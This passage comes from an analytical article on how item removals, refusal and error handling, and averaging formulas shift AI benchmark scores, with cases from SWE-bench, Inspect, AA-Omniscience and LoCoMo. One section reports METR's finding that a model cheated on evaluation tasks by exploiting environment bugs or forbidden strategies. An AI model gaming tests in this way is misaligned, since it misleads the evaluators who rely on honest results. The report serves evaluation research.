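The narrower rule has better support. Human reviewers fully agreed with 92% of the 25 major findings they checked on SWE-bench Verified. In a separate check of findings from 12 benchmarks, made without the records of earlier attempts, they fully agreed with 73% of the major ones and 63% of the minor ones. The broader rule also removes tasks that are solvable by the paper's own definition, so part of the extra gain may come from making the benchmark easier.

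#### When language models judge the questions

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a stricter test, in which the team removed an item from the Arabic benchmarks only when three language models all flagged it. In one of these benchmarks, an item's answer key gave NATO 15 members, but it now has 32. The team removed 5.3% of the items across 15 benchmark sets.

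MedAraBench, a medical test, lost far more, shrinking by 18.2% from 4,927 items to 4,031. The models' scores rose by 9.26 points on average, compared with average gains of between 1 and just over 3 points on the other benchmarks for which the report gives changes.

Removing 18.2% of the medical questions raised models' scores by an average of 9.26 points. By the omitted-share formula, the models therefore scored about 51 points lower on the removed questions than on the others. The difference was about 78 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gained 14.27 points, but only about 6 points for Hala-1.2B, a small model that gained 1.08 points.

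Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes that language models share. When a key is wrong, a strong model gets no credit for a correct answer, while a weak model loses little because it gets so many questions of every kind wrong anyway. If the three judges make the same mistake as the models under test, they will flag a correct key, and a question that the strong models really did get wrong will be removed. Requiring all three judges to agree protects much less against a shared mistake than against a mistake by one judge.

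*Jais 3* reports that the rankings stayed essentially unchanged, but the gaps between models changed. On MedAraBench, the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Hala-1.2B grew by 13 points. The team had an interest in the result because it was testing its own models, but its largest model gained slightly less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team also released the discarded items, so Arabic-speaking doctors could check whether the answer keys were wrong.

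Khudov (2026), in *OenoBench*, measured how far language-model judges can differ from people. The benchmark has 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, each based on a documented fact. A panel of three models tried to answer the questions without seeing that fact, to flag those answerable from general knowledge. On a calibration sample, the panel appeared able to solve about 83% of the questions this way, while a human reviewer solved about 12%.

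The panel flagged 1,601 questions in the final benchmark, and Khudov labeled them but kept them all. Removing them would have cut nearly half the benchmark and biased the remainder toward whatever the panel happened not to know. The 16 tested configurations, which include some models both with and without extended reasoning, scored on average 32.6 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, so removing the flagged questions would also have lowered their scores by about 16 points.

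### Auditing only the questions a model failed

Checking every task in a benchmark takes a lot of work, and a task that a good model keeps failing is an obvious place to look for a fault. Checking only those tasks finds faults well, but it is a poor way to correct a score, because removing a task the model failed can only raise its score.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that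 the description did not mention, and the remaining seven had other problems.

This audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks it found mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, but the true share is unknown. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI also started from tasks that models failed. Epoch AI found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved, reviewed 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. It then estimated an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark.

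In an invented example, someone uses such an audit to recompute the scores of systems A and B, which each solve 400 of 500 tasks. The auditors review A's 100 failures and find 82 faulty tasks, 50 of which B passed. They do not review the tasks A passed, which include another 50 faulty ones, all of which B failed.

| | All 500 tasks | 82 faulty tasks removed | All 132 faulty tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
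| System A | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 400 of 418 (95.7%) | 350 of 368 (95.1%) |
| System B | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 350 of 418 (83.7%) | 350 of 368 (95.1%) |

The two systems are tied before the audit. A leads by 12 points after the partial audit, and the full audit restores the tie. The auditors had compiled the list from A's failures, so it favoured A even though it applied to both systems.

Models do sometimes pass faulty tasks, as the example assumes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from later versions of the software, which let it pass.

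Newer results support the same conclusion. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.00%, or 485 of 500 tasks. If the run used all 500, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty. Removing those 82 would put its score between 96.4% and 100%. Removing the same tasks could therefore add many points to o3's score but might slightly lower a later model's.

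OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark rather than publish corrected scores, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks built in a similar way. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The second audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while in a separate review by five engineers per task the count was 249 (34.1%). The Decoder describes one case in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

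The faults here must affect tasks that models passed as well as tasks they failed. The best score that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks, which leaves 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, that model passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, it passed at least 105. One reason a model can pass a broken task is that some tests accept an incomplete fix. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. Removing those tasks would take away credit that models should not have received.

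The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so only the filter checked the other 445. Any faults it missed are as hard to see as the image questions that Huang and colleagues' first filter missed.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing* faces a related objection, that an auditor given records of earlier attempts may flag tasks simply because the agent failed them. The paper tested this by comparing audits with and without the records. On most benchmarks, the auditor flagged a similar or larger share of tasks that the agent had passed when it had the records than when it did not. Failure alone therefore cannot explain the extra flags, but it could still have had a milder influence.

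#### When every model failed

Removing failed questions does less damage if every model failed them. After an audit of the whole benchmark, Khudov reviewed 97 wine questions that all 16 configurations had answered incorrectly. He removed 54 as defective and nine as borderline, and kept 34 that were merely hard.

No model had answered any of the 63 removed questions correctly, so each model's number of correct answers stayed the same while the total number of questions fell from 3,329 to 3,266. This raised the score of the best model, o3, from 82.0% to 83.6%, and that of the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 52.3% to 53.3%. Removing only questions that every model got wrong cannot change the ranking, but it leaves in any defective question that even one model got right by luck.

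### What makes a removal defensible

Removing a task is easiest to defend when the rule for removal was set before anyone saw the results. In the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, developers judged whether each task's description and tests were adequate, which they could do without knowing how any model had done. Results may reasonably prompt a search for faults, as low scores did for OpenTWBench, but the search should then cover the whole benchmark, including the questions that models answered correctly. The penfieldlabs audit of LoCoMo checked all 1,540 questions in its scope, so the 99 errors it found were not selected from one system's mistakes.

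The same list should then apply to every model in a comparison. Scores on 477 and 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks do not meet this condition. If both evaluators had released a result for each task, anyone could recompute both scores on the shared tasks. A common list is not enough, as the example of systems A and B shows, but without one, even a justified removal can favour whichever model had more of its difficult tasks removed.

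The evaluator should also publish the list of removed items, so that anyone who disagrees with a removal can put the items back and recalculate the score. OpenAI released its annotations for the original SWE-bench tasks, and the OpenTWBench and Jais 3 teams released the items they withdrew. A reader who knows only that GPT-5's evaluation used 477 tasks can work out that removing the other 23 changed the score by at most 4.6 points, but not whether the removal raised or lowered it.

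## Responses that get no verdict: errors, refusals, unreadable answers and discarded runs

An item can be in the evaluation when a run begins and still have no effect on the score. After a crash, a refusal, an unreadable answer or a grader failure, evaluators have to decide whether to count the item as wrong or leave it out of the denominator. They don't all make the same choice, and sometimes they discard a finished attempt.

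### How the Inspect harness decides

By default, Inspect leaves errors and unreadable grader verdicts out of the accuracy calculation, so UK AISI's example of four items gives an accuracy of 1/2 instead of 1/4. The `score_on_error` setting makes Inspect grade whatever the model had produced before the error. With that setting, if the third item failed while the model was still working and its unfinished answer earns zero, accuracy falls to 1/3.

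| Item | What happened | Default, with the run continuing | Unfinished work graded | Fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | incorrect answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | error while the model was working | left out | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | unreadable verdict from the grader | left out | left out | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | **1/2** | **1/3** | **1/4** |

The model's responses are the same in all three columns. The setting doesn't help if the grading code itself fails, because the item still has no score.

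Refusals can be counted in the denominator or left out in the same way. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default doesn't treat a response stopped by a content filter as an error. It grades whatever text exists, which will normally get no credit. The `fail_on_refusal` setting turns such a refusal into an error. Evaluators can also let a run continue as long as errors affect no more than, say, 10% of the items. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right and 22 wrong, and refuses the other eight. The default gives a score of 70%. With both settings on, the run finishes, the eight refusals are excluded, and the score is 70 of 92, or 76%.

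Retrying failed items can give every item a verdict, but it can also distort the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of every 100 attempts, gives a wrong answer in 25, and makes a mistake that causes a crash in the other 25. Counting crashes as failures gives a score of 50%. If the harness repeats every crashed attempt until one finishes, coverage is full but the expected score rises to 50 of 75, or 67%. UK AISI warns of this kind of bias and advises evaluators to check whether results for retried items differ noticeably from the rest.

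#### Repeated attempts

Because Inspect's default average skips attempts without a verdict, it can hide how many are missing. An invented example with two items and four attempts at each shows how far this can go:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| Item B | correct | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | 1.0 |

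The accuracy is 75%, and the summary lists two scored items and no unscored ones, although only five of the eight attempts have verdicts. If the three missing verdicts counted as wrong, item B would score 0.25 and the accuracy would be 37.5%. The same averaging step turns the label for "no answer" into an ordinary zero, so the combined score can't show whether a model gave no answer or a wrong one. Inspect still keeps the result of each attempt, which an auditor can check.

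### Counting every missing answer as wrong

Some benchmarks avoid these problems by keeping every question in the denominator. *MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 5,038 questions about long audio recordings in 16 languages. It retries requests that fail because of temporary network or server faults. After that, an empty response, a refusal or a recording too large for the model to accept counts as a wrong answer. It reports coverage separately, as the share of questions that received a valid response.

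Coverage ranges from 94.46% to 100% across the ten models. Because Yang and colleagues also publish the number of correct answers, it is possible to work out what each model would have scored on its valid responses alone:

| Model | Correct | Valid responses | Coverage | Score on all 5,038 | Score on valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3,698 | 5,036 | 99.96% | 73.40% | 73.43% |
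| Doubao seed 2.0 Lite | 2,867 | 4,916 | 97.58% | 56.91% | 58.32% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 2,345 | 4,759 | 94.46% | 46.55% | 49.28% |

The choice of denominator changes Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash's score by 2.7 points and Doubao's by 1.4, but changes the other eight models' scores by less than 0.1 each. It does not change the ranking here. The coverage table gives one figure per model, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash's 279 missing responses came mostly from one language or from the longest recordings.

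A model can also have high coverage without receiving what it needed to answer. Audio Flamingo Next 8B accepts only the first 30 minutes of a recording, and half of the recordings last longer than 36.8 minutes. It returned valid responses to 99.96% of the questions but answered 13.6% correctly. Some questions concerned parts of the recording that the model never received. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the score as a measure of the complete system, including its input limit.

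*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an even stricter rule to 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing examinations in 11 health professions. It counts refusals, unreadable answers, technical errors and missing outputs as wrong. The total excludes, for every model, 93 questions for which the health ministry published no usable answer. Xun and colleagues argue that a licensing examination measures correct answers, and that a fixed denominator stops a model from raising its score by declining hard questions.

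### Leaving missing answers out

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) takes the opposite approach to technical failures and unreadable replies. Its 142 questions cover Australian clinical rules, such as those on which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein gave each question to 28 models twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein calls each combination of model, question and condition a cell, so there are 7,952 cells.

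Thirty-eight cells, about 0.5%, have no score. Twenty-eight of them belong to one question, for which Epstein had given every model an outdated rule. The other ten are six unreadable replies, three timeouts and one request that a provider rejected for exceeding its rate limit.

Epstein also calculates the scores with unreadable replies counted as wrong. Three of the six replies affect the main score, which uses the questions asked without the rule. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 82.2% (111 of 135) to 81.0% (111 of 137), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 74.3% to 73.7%. These changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the exclusions matter little for the models on the board.

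But the 38 missing cells do not include two models that Epstein left off the board. A provider rejected all 284 requests to Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284. Including both would raise the missing cells to 389 of 8,520, or 4.6%. Epstein discloses both exclusions and had good reason for them, since a score for Qwen would have rested on a biased subset of questions. Still, the rate of missing data is low partly because these two models were left out.

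A single study can use different rules for different benchmarks. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through both ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's programming interface, using questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. When neither software nor a person could tell which option a BBQ response had chosen, they dropped the response, which removed 7 of 2,376 (0.3%). On SafetyBench, they followed the original benchmark's procedure and gave each unresolved response a randomly chosen option, which affected 32 of 2,436 (1.3%).

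Under the random rule, an unreadable response can earn credit. Most SafetyBench questions have two options, so about half of the 32 unreadable responses would count as correct by luck. That adds at most about 0.7 points compared with counting them as wrong, a small effect that would grow with the number of unreadable responses.

The rules differ most for unreadable answers and refusals:

| Evaluation | Unreadable answer | Refusal |
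|---|---|---|
| Inspect, default settings | wrong | graded as it stands, normally zero |
| MuLA-Bench | wrong | wrong |
| JMed48k | wrong | wrong |
| AusClinBench | left out | stays in the denominator, with its own rate |
| BBQ, as Encarnación and colleagues ran it | left out | left out |
| SafetyBench, as Encarnación and colleagues ran it | random option | left out, though none occurred |

### Why the losses concentrate in particular categories

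Missing verdicts are rarely spread evenly across a benchmark, because the cause is often a feature of the item. Time limits cut off the longest tasks, input limits exclude the largest files, and content filters can block questions on sensitive subjects. Strict answer formats produce more unreadable answers when a question needs several values than when it needs one letter. Overall coverage can therefore be high even when one category is missing most of its verdicts.

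A rule for handling refusals can be especially damaging where refusing is correct. In LoCoMo's category 5, discarding refusals would remove the correct responses and keep the invented answers. The category would still be in the benchmark, but a model could only score zero on the remaining responses.

Encarnación and colleagues found six refusals, all on BBQ and all without web search. These came from four prompts, all of which, the researchers note, mention protected characteristics such as religion or age. This is weak evidence that refusals within BBQ concentrate on such prompts, because BBQ is about social groups and most of its prompts mention these characteristics. The contrast with SafetyBench, which had no refusals in 2,436 responses, is a little more informative.

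The refusals were also inconsistent. Each prompt was run three times under each condition, and three of the four prompts never got more than one refusal in a set of three runs. If an evaluator excludes refusals and averages the remaining runs, these prompts appear fully covered.

### Refusals removed from bias tests

Evaluators of social bias often discard refusals before scoring, because a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request" contains little to analyse. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested what this step removes.

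The study used two sets of 60 prompts about people who differ in nationality (American or North Korean) and mental-health history. The first set asks how the model would feel about the person in an everyday situation, such as renting them a room. The second asks what action to take in a situation such as a request for housing assistance. Three small open models answered each prompt in two versions, giving 360 responses per set.

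The filter treated a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it was shorter than 50 characters. After partly checking the matches by hand, Kashif and colleagues counted 154 refusals among the 720 responses. All of them came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Llama's responses | American prompts | North Korean prompts | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
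| First set: refused | 20 of 60 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 2.15 |
| First set: left after removing refusals | 40 | 17 | |
| Second set: refused | 33 of 60 (55%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 1.76 |
| Second set: left after removing refusals | 27 | 2 | |

Removing refusals leaves 79% of the responses across both sets and all three models, but only 3% for Llama's treatment of North Koreans in the second set. A bias score can detect hostile wording in those two remaining responses, but it can't reflect the 58 refusals. If refusals are removed before scoring, the bias score can't show unequal refusal, however good the scoring method is.

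Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem, because it made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated. Kashif and colleagues scored the refusals with seven instruments: two lists of biased or hurtful words, a trained toxicity classifier and four language-model judges. On one of the word lists, Bias-Lexicon, the responses about North Koreans in the first set had an average bias score 2.16 times that of the responses about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, because polite refusals contain almost no words on the list. The ratios from two of the judges also fell, from 2.38 to 2.03 and from 4.96 to 3.78. The other two judges flagged most responses of every kind, so they could not separate the groups.

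The other word list, HurtLex, appeared to detect the problem in the first set only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. Its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18, but was 0.77 without that entry.

Each instrument judges one response at a time, so it cannot detect unequal refusal, which shows up only when someone compares groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group and the bias score among the responses that answer the prompt. They would also separately count responses that begin with a disclaimer and then answer, since those were distributed differently across the groups than outright refusals were.

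Small details of the filter can change the result too. In the second set, 20 of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the original search pattern did not match. Without a correction, the filter would have found 71 refusals instead of 91, and the ratio between the groups would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The study shows that a refusal filter can hide a large difference, but not how common this is. Only one of the three models refused anything, and all three are small. The prompts were designed to provoke bias, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Llama may also have refused some North Korean prompts because of economic sanctions, so nationality bias may not explain the whole gap. The point about scoring holds despite these limits, because the filter removes refusals whatever their cause.

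### Discarding runs in which the model cheated

An evaluator may also distrust a complete, readable result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

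METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
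| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the estimates differ only in how they treat the cheating runs. Counting these runs as failures is METR's standard method and works like a fixed denominator. It is a sensible measure of how often the model completes tasks within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it did not properly complete.

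Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. It also left several informative long tasks with no data. Those tasks matter most for estimating a long time horizon, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Losing the same number of short tasks would probably have affected the estimate much less.

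METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. Changing the denominator could not recover the missing information, because that would have required new runs without cheating.

### The case against fixed denominators

A score with a fixed denominator is hard to manipulate by leaving items out, but it counts wrong answers, abstentions and server failures all as zero. Users may care a great deal about which of these problems they have.

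AusClinBench shows how much the total can conceal. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large have similar accuracy on the 136 questions that count for each of them:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84 (61.8%) | 20 (14.7%) | 32 (23.5%) |
| Mistral Large | 81 (59.6%) | 0 (0.0%) | 55 (40.4%) |

Mistral Large gave 23 more wrong answers. In a clinic, someone can look up the answer to a question the model declined, but may act on a wrong answer without checking it. Epstein handles this well by keeping declined questions in the denominator and reporting all three rates. Dividing only by the attempted questions would raise Kimi's score to 72.4%, but that is a different measure with its own problems.

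Treating refusals as errors can also distort an experiment. Xun and colleagues tested models on 2,579 questions with and without their accompanying images. The fall in accuracy is meant to show how much a model relies on the images. Without them, GPT-5 mini refused 20.3% of the questions and GPT-5 refused 11.2%, often responding that the figure was missing. Almost no other model refused.

To find out whether the refusals were reasonable, the team asked the two models to guess. GPT-5 mini got 24.5% right and GPT-5 got 25.0%, when random guessing would get about 20%. The models had been right that they could not answer. The measured effect of the images depends on what happens to those refusals:

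| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Questions left out | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Replaced with the accuracy of the forced guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

Counting refusals as wrong makes GPT-5 mini appear to benefit from images more than any of the other 19 models tested. Under either alternative way of scoring refusals, it falls behind GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose gain is 20.4 points. Because refusals stay in the denominator, models can also score higher by guessing than by refusing. GPT-5 mini could have gained about five points in the test without images by guessing where it refused.

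However, leaving the refused questions out removes the ones where the images helped most. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini answered about 66% of the refused questions correctly when it had the images, about 41 points more than when it was forced to guess. On the other questions, the images added only 12 points. Xun and colleagues say that both alternatives describe the use of images better than their main figure does, but the estimate based on forced guesses has the stronger claim because it keeps every question.

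Equipment failure is the clearest case against applying the rule mechanically. Gemma 4 31B would have scored 0% on AusClinBench because a provider rejected every request, and that score would not have measured what the model knows. When so many requests fail, the model should get no score.

For an ordinary run with a few failures, the objections to a fixed-denominator score are mostly to publishing it alone. An evaluator can retry technical faults, keep the full item count as the denominator, and state how many of the zeros came from wrong answers, refusals, unreadable answers and technical failures. Inspect already has labels for most of these causes, including `refusal`, `no_response`, `invalid_response_format` and `grader_failed`. But UK AISI notes that the label is optional, and that averaging repeated attempts can discard it when the attempts failed for different reasons.

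## Formulas that restrict or reweight the denominator

Some items may have little or no influence on the headline score even when the model answers every item and the grader grades every response. The formula may count only certain kinds of response in the denominator, or weight some items much more heavily than others. A score that combines several benchmarks may also leave out any benchmark for which a model has no result.

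### Rates that leave out some responses

Tests of factual knowledge often sort responses into four kinds: correct, partly correct, wrong and declined. Accuracy divides the correct answers by all responses. A conditional rate divides by only some of them, and two such rates are common:

**accuracy = correct / all responses**

**accuracy among attempted answers = correct / (correct + partly correct + wrong)**

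**hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + declined)**

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The denominator is the number of responses that were not fully correct. The rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one.

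SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, shows how far the three measures can diverge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers for two of the company's models, with no category for partly correct ones:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| **Accuracy** | 22% | 24% |
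| **Accuracy among attempted answers** | 22 / 48 = 46% | 24 / 99 = 24% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead on the other two measures because it declined about half the questions, while o4-mini guessed at nearly all of them. The term "hallucination rate" is also ambiguous. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all responses, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini.

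A useless model can get a perfect score on either conditional rate. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest has 100% accuracy on the questions it attempts, and a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero.

#### The same number of errors, two very different rates

The hallucination rate can also make a better model look worse. Suppose two models answer the same 100 invented questions:

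| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among attempted answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Model B | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89% | 10 / 15 = 67% |

Both models give ten wrong answers, and Model B gives 35 more correct ones. Model B's hallucination rate is still more than three times as high, because the denominator excludes its 85 correct answers and includes only the other 15 responses. The rate does show that Model B guessed two times out of three when it lacked the answer. But the two rates cover different questions, and Model B's 15 are probably harder than most of Model A's 50.

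The current leader on AA-Omniscience resembles Model B. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the October 2026 version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting as the most accurate model, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, which must be about 12 / 21, or 57%. Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.

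The lowest hallucination rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and 8% for LFM3-1.7B. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reported a rate of 88% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, when it came out.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give many wrong answers. In the benchmark's first results, from 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the 84% it did not get right), nearly twice Fable 5.2's share, although Fable's hallucination rate is more than double Haiku's. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably favours the older model.

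That removal affects the measures differently. If ten of the 50 questions Model A answered correctly are later withdrawn, its accuracy falls from 50% to 44% (40 of 90), but its hallucination rate stays at 20%, because that rate's denominator excludes correct answers.

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, avoids the shrinking denominator:

**Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all responses**

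The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and a declined question leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises a model's score on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Models A and B score 40 and 75. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the index, which is that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to doing this, as the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

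#### The bias score in BBQ

BBQ, the test of social bias that Encarnación and colleagues ran through ChatGPT, uses a restricted denominator too. Each question is about two people from different social groups, and the options are one person, the other person, or "unknown". Half of the questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text does not settle the matter and "unknown" is correct. In the others, the text identifies the right person. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022), who introduced the test in *BBQ*, score the second kind as follows:

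**bias score = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1**

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that answers match and contradict the stereotype equally often. The denominator excludes every "unknown" response. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions whose answers are given in the text. It answers "unknown" to 90 and names a person in the other ten, matching the stereotype eight times. Its bias score is 0.6, a high score based on only ten responses. The 90 "unknown" answers are all wrong, but they don't affect the score.

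For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply the same expression by (1 − accuracy), on the grounds that biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. This restores the full denominator. Only "unknown" is correct on these questions, so 1 − accuracy is the share of responses that named a person, and the product simplifies to:

**bias score on ambiguous questions = (answers that match the stereotype − answers that contradict it) / all responses**

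A model that answers "unknown" 98 times and gives two stereotyped answers would score 1 without the multiplication and 0.02 with it. The simplification is exact only if every response is one of the three options. If an evaluator counts unreadable responses as wrong, for example, those responses lower the accuracy and push the score away from zero, even though they express no bias.

### Items that weigh more than others

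When a benchmark has several categories, its headline score can average over items or over categories. With K categories, the formulas are:

**micro average = correct answers in all categories / items in all categories**

**macro average = (score in category 1 + … + score in category K) / K**

Large categories dominate a micro average, while in a macro average an item in a small category counts for more than an item in a large one.

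The choice can decide which system is ahead. Memori Labs sells a memory system for language models, and Borro, Macarini and colleagues (2026), in *Memori*, compare it with Zep and others on LoCoMo without the adversarial category. They weight each category by its number of questions, and Memori leads Zep by 81.95% to 79.09%. If the four categories weigh equally, Zep leads by 76.47% to 76.12%:

| Category | Items | Memori | Zep, as printed | Zep, matched by category number |
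|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, multi-hop | 282 | 72.70% | 69.16% | 79.43% |
| 2, temporal | 321 | 80.37% | 83.33% | 69.16% |
| 3, open-domain | 96 | 63.54% | 73.96% | 73.96% |
| 4, single-hop | 830 | 87.87% | 79.43% | 83.33% |
| **Micro average, as published** | 1,529 | 81.95% | 79.09% | 79.09% |
| **Macro average** | | 76.12% | 76.47% | 76.47% |

Memori trails by more than ten points on open-domain questions, which make up 6% of the items but count for a quarter of the macro average. One open-domain question therefore affects that average as much as 8.6 single-hop questions.

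The table needs its last column because the published comparison mixes up the categories. Borro and colleagues credit Zep's figures to *Knowing What is Missing*, but the row is identical to one in *MIRIX* (2025), a paper on another memory system. *Knowing What is Missing* lists *MIRIX* among several papers that attached the category names to the wrong numbers. The item counts confirm this error. Weighting Zep's figures by the counts under the printed headings gives 78.0%, while matching them by category number gives 79.08% on the usual 1,540 questions, almost exactly the published total.

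Memori's row uses the correct names, so the paper compares Memori's single-hop score with Zep's multi-hop score. Borro and colleagues conclude that Memori beats Zep on multi-hop questions and trails on temporal ones. When the categories are matched, Memori instead trails by 6.7 points on multi-hop questions and leads by 11.2 on temporal ones. The macro average doesn't change, because it is still the average of the same four scores.

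Zep's lead in the macro average is also very fragile, since two more correct open-domain answers would have put Memori ahead. The Zep figures come from a single run. *Knowing What is Missing* reports a separate run in which Zep scored 78.94% by item and 74.42% with equal category weights, which leaves Memori ahead on both. So the two systems are roughly tied on the macro average, and Memori clearly leads only on the micro average.

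Memori Labs' announcement, *Releasing Our LoCoMo Benchmark Paper*, reprints the scores without the number of questions in each category, so a reader of that page could calculate the macro average but could not check the published average.

#### Noise in small categories

An average that weights categories equally is usually less precise. If the questions are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of Memori's macro average is about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.0 for its micro average. The 96 open-domain questions account for nearly two-thirds of the macro average's variance, because each category contributes in inverse proportion to its size.

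*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes the same effect in a leaderboard that gave six benchmarks equal weight. The composite behaves like its smallest benchmark, while pooling all the items gives a result that mostly reflects the largest.

A micro average makes sense when the benchmark's mix of questions resembles what users will ask. A macro average is better when each ability matters in its own right and category sizes merely reflect how the benchmark was built, but small categories then need enough questions to give a stable score.

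Repeated items accidentally get extra weight. *Knowing What is Missing* found 12 repeated questions in LoCoMo, 11 of them within the single-hop category. Those 11 questions count twice in a score out of 1,540. Borro and colleagues use the corrected count, so their table has 830 single-hop questions instead of 841. The twelfth repeated question is listed once as single-hop and once as adversarial, although a question can't be both answerable and unanswerable from the same conversation.

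#### Equal weights depend on the grouping

"Equal weight" means little until someone says what is being weighted. BabyLM is a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the formula for its 2026 leaderboard, which averages nine components equally. Seven are language tasks and two compare the model with human behaviour. If N is the average of the seven and H the average of the two, then:

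**overall score = (7N + 2H) / 9**

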